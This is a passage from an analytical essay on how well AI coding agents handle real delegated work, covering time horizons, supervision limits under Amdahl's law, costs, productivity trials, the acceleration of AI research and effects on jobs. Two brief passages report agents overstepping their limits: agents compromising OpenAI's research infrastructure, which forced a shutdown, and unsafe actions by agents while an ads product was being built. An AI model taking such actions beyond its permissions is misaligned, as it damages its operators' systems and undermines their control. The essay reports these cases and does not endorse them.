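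Critics have replied that some requests are impossible. For example, a researcher may ask an agent to make a wrong idea work. But METR designs its tasks to have a solution. The table shows how the October horizons change if a given share of requests at every length is impossible and the curve applies only to the rest.

| Share of requests that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
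| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 15% | 3.5 hours | 33 minutes |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 78 minutes |

The objection matters, since setting aside 30% of requests as impossible would lengthen the 80% horizon almost fivefold. But that alone would not close a 33-fold gap, and agents would still complete only about 27% of the possible two-day (16-hour) tasks.

Another reply is that people change what they delegate. As agents improve, researchers hand them harder work, which lowers the success rate and hides some of the progress. OpenAI's September post found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks. But people also learn which jobs suit an agent, which would raise the success rate without any improvement in the model. The Rundown AI gives this as a possible reason for part of the rise since March. The changing mix of tasks could therefore have pushed the figures either way.

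OpenAI's figures cover some engineering as well as research, because OpenAI counts people who build research infrastructure as researchers. The 75% failure rate that Udinmwen reported was for complex coding, which is also engineering. Both facts weaken a reasonable objection to applying OpenAI's figures to Altman's software agent, which is that research may be harder to delegate than ordinary engineering because its goals are vaguer and more of its attempts fail.

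Naam's comparison has its own weakness, because its benchmark time horizons are converted from scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many subjects, rather than measured directly by METR. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Converting the overall score could therefore overstate the programming ability of OpenAI's model. Anthropic's agents may also do better on real work than OpenAI's or Google's, but Anthropic has not published comparable records.

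The most important difference is probably familiarity with the code. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know the company's code, a delegated task estimated at two hours could be a 10- to 36-hour task on METR's scale, because METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. Combined with a modest share of impossible requests, that could account for all of Naam's gap. The benchmark and the records would then both be accurate, but for different kinds of work.

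The records are a better match for Altman's description, because the engineer he describes is also an insider. Going by the records, agents in late 2026 could, without help, finish about half of the tasks that take an insider two or three hours and perhaps a fifth of those that take two days.

### Other knowledge work

Altman also asked readers to imagine such agents in every other field of knowledge work, where there is less evidence and it is less favourable. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on complete freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video. In October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of them. That result is over a year old, and models have improved greatly since. More recently, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard the organisation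 expects of its employees. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.

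## What happens when agents are used in large numbers

Altman imagined a thousand agents, or a million, and also expected them to need a lot of human supervision. These two ideas conflict, because a company can copy an agent as often as it likes but has a limited number of people to supervise the copies.

### The limit set by human time

Suppose a share s of some work needs a person's time and agents do the rest. Output per person then cannot rise by more than a factor of 1/s, however many agents there are. The limit is tenfold if people must do 10% of the work and twofold if they must do half. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made a similar argument in 1967 about computers with many processors.

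A small number of agents is enough to reach the limit. At 10%, every ten days of work needs one day from a person and nine from agents. An engineer who keeps several tasks going at once can therefore use nine agents that work at human speed, and a tenth agent would be idle. To keep a thousand agents busy with two-day tasks, the engineer could spend only about a minute on each task.

A company with a thousand agents will therefore need a team of supervisors. If each agent finishes a two-day task in two days, the team receives 500 results a day. Reviewing each one for half an hour takes 250 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 31 people. The team would deliver the work of a thousand engineers only if every result was good.

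The table adds two lower success rates for two-day tasks: 70%, which METR's benchmark suggests for GPT-6 Astra, and 20%, which OpenAI's records suggest for real work. It assumes reviewers catch every failure, and it compares each person's output with that of an engineer without agents.

| Success rate | Output per person if the team discards failures | Output per person if the team redoes failures by hand | People needed to review and redo |
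|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| 70% | 22 | 3.0 | 331 |
| 20% | 6.4 | 1.2 | 831 |

A team can discard failures if it has a long list of optional improvements and doesn't mind which ones get done. But most companies need particular features, and at 20% success a team that redoes every failure gains very little. This understates the gain for a good team, which would pick tasks that suit agents and correct a struggling agent halfway through. Still, failures clearly matter more than review time. At 70% success, doubling the review to an hour would add 31 people to the 300 already doing repairs.

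By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. At the August ratio, there would be about 320 researchers for every thousand agents, though those researchers also do work besides supervising agents.

Large numbers of agents create security work as well. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service it used for training and restored it with much tighter restrictions. Reinforcement learning training fell sharply while teams adapted. Estimates of review time per task don't include this kind of disruption.

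### Two rewrites and a new product

Engineers have nevertheless used agents to produce large amounts of code with very few people. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described porting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The project had about 535,000 lines, and the port took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude. That is about 49,000 lines a day, or 100 lines a minute over an eight-hour day. Nobody can review code that fast, so most of the checking must have been automatic.

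*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex newsletter, November 2026) describes a similar project. GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, led most of the work. The engineer estimated that the AI cost about $120,000, or 15 cents a line, and that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. For a team of five, that would be five to ten years of engineers' time, so the AI bill was probably small compared with the salaries it saved.

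Rewrites suit agents unusually well. The old program serves as a specification, so nobody has to decide what the new one should do. An agent can translate a file, compile it, run the existing tests and compare the results with the old program's behaviour, then correct the code until they match. Many agents can do this at once on different files, and a person has to step in mainly when an agent gets stuck. In Amdahl's terms, s is very small. But the tests cover only the behaviour someone thought to test, and the team has to maintain hundreds of thousands of lines that probably nobody has read closely.

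InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) describes a case in which the agents had no existing program to copy. At the conference, OpenAI's Brian Yang described how the company built ChatGPT's advertising product with its Codex agents and no human-written code. InfoQ calls it a $100 million product built in six weeks, although the $100 million is probably due more to ChatGPT's audience than to the code.

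Yang's team used several layers of tests, ran agents in isolated environments where they could do little damage, and reviewed proposed changes in batches so that people didn't have to switch tasks whenever an agent finished. Yang still reported unsafe actions by agents and code "slop", which looks plausible but is poor. Yang advised adopting agents gradually, and the talk presented engineers as managers of agents. Yang's case is closer to Altman's coworker than the rewrites are, because people had to decide what the product should do.

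All three examples are successes, and people are more likely to write up successes. The examples also come from companies that sell coding agents. OpenAI makes Codex, GitHub makes Copilot, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025.

### What agents cost

In March 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI was considering charging $2,000 a month for an agent aimed at well-paid knowledge workers, about $10,000 for a software developer agent and $20,000 for a PhD-level research agent. At $10,000 a month, one software agent would cost $120,000 a year, which is in the range of a junior engineer's salary in the United States. A thousand would cost $120 million a year, and a million $120 billion.

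OpenAI's researchers have since reached that level of use. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, or about $12,600 in a month of 21 working days. A researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day. In November, Udinmwen put the highest bills at $23,000 a day, or $5.75 million over a 250-day working year. Token prices have fallen steeply, so bills this large mean extremely heavy use.

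The next table shows how much an engineer's output would have to rise to justify these bills, if the engineer costs the company $1,000 a day. The last column gives the largest share of the work that could still need human time, calculated with Amdahl's law.

| AI bill per day | Output needed to break even | Largest possible human share |
|---|---|---|
| $600 | 1.6 times | 63% |
| $7,000 | 8 times | 13% |
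| $23,000 | 24 times | 4% |

The median bill is easy to justify, but the highest one makes sense only if people do almost none of the work themselves. OpenAI's researchers probably cost much more than $1,000 a day, so a smaller productivity gain would cover the bill. The company also pays its own running costs rather than the list price, so its staff can use agents in ways a customer couldn't afford.

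OpenAI expects that as agents take over more work, the tasks that are hardest to automate will fill more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. For example, a researcher might split a 40-hour week equally between writing code and deciding what to try. If agents cut the coding to two hours, the same work takes 22 hours, and deciding accounts for 91% of it. Better coding agents could then save at most two more hours.

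Computing power is another bottleneck. In August, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since records began in January 2025, but the company also had much more computing power by then. OpenAI's November study includes lines of code changed and experiments run in its measures of research output. Both are easy to count, but bad code also adds lines, and an experiment can be a waste of time.

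### Do people get more done?

METR measured AI's effect on productivity more directly in a randomised trial from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers thought AI had made them faster, overestimating its effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. Agents have improved so much since then that the slowdown is now mostly of historical interest.

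METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers now took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these results unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

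When developers withhold tasks from a trial, it can miss most of AI's benefit. Suppose ten tasks take equally long by hand, and AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 90% on the other three. The average saving is 34%, but if developers withhold those three, the trial measures only 10%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made more people unwilling to give up AI. Some developers could not say how long a task took, because they worked on something else while the agent ran. A trial that times one task at a time is therefore least reliable for people who run many agents, as Altman imagined.

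Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's judgement. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how much AI had helped them. The median answers were 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for the value of their work, depending on how METR phrased the question. One reason for the gap is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as making an interactive dashboard that hardly matters to the project.

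Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests a larger effect. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there for 11 weeks, who interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data.

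Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported METR's estimate as Anthropic developing its AI systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. The estimate is narrower than that, because it covers only well-specified tasks. It is based on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models.

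METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast by the main estimate, and about 1.3 times as fast by the estimate that includes other companies.

Outsiders cannot check METR's reasons for that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Still, the result seems to have been unexpected. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a large acceleration, and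 that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers' work much more than twice as fast. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If each used to contribute half, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so tripling that pace takes nine times the labour.

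Cotra allows for uncertainty in the first step and gets a range of four to nine times. The easiest discoveries also run out sooner when research speeds up, which raises Cotra's best guess to about ten times. Anthropic's staff have informally reported about twelve.

The answer depends heavily on the exponent assumed for labour. If it were 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling the pace would take about five times the labour instead of nine. A tenfold gain is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's records, in which Claude led 26% of research and development work in August. If people did the other 74% at their old speed, Amdahl's law would limit the gain to 1.35 times. Cotra's figure could be right only if Claude also makes people several times faster at the work they lead.

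Cotra adds that a tenfold gain is more like giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes than giving each a team of ten, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Altman's thousand copies would not provide the same gain on work that cannot be divided among them.

### Jobs

Early-career software developers have the most to fear from a junior virtual coworker. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. The number of employed developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% from its late-2022 peak to July 2025, while employment of more experienced developers held steady or grew. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of young workers still declined in relative terms after the economists controlled for shocks that affected whole companies.

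Coding agents probably did not cause most of that decline, because it began around the release of ChatGPT, and even in early 2025 agents could handle only short tasks. Chatbots and tools that complete a line of code may have contributed earlier, and employers may have hired less because they expected better AI.

Several explanations don't involve AI. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then had too many staff. Interest rates rose quickly from March 2022, which made it more expensive to fund products that would earn money only years later. From 2022, American tax law also made companies deduct the cost of software development over at least five years instead of all at once. Congress reversed the rule for domestic work in July 2025. Allowing for company-wide shocks removes some of these effects, but not all of them if companies that need to save money stop hiring juniors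 first.

According to Axios, a November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause.

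A hiring slowdown could result from agents taking over junior work, since a company can leave a vacancy open, but it could also follow from an earlier hiring boom. The fall since April 2023 makes up less than half of the 1.5 million, and the rest depends on whether the old trend would have continued without AI.

Higher productivity does not necessarily reduce the number of engineers. If each engineer produces twice as much, employment falls only if demand for software less than doubles, and people usually find new uses for software when it gets cheaper. Young developers could still be worse off while the profession grows, because supervising agents requires enough experience to recognise bad work. People outside engineering may also do some of the new work, since OpenAI has found that agents expand what its own employees in other roles can do.
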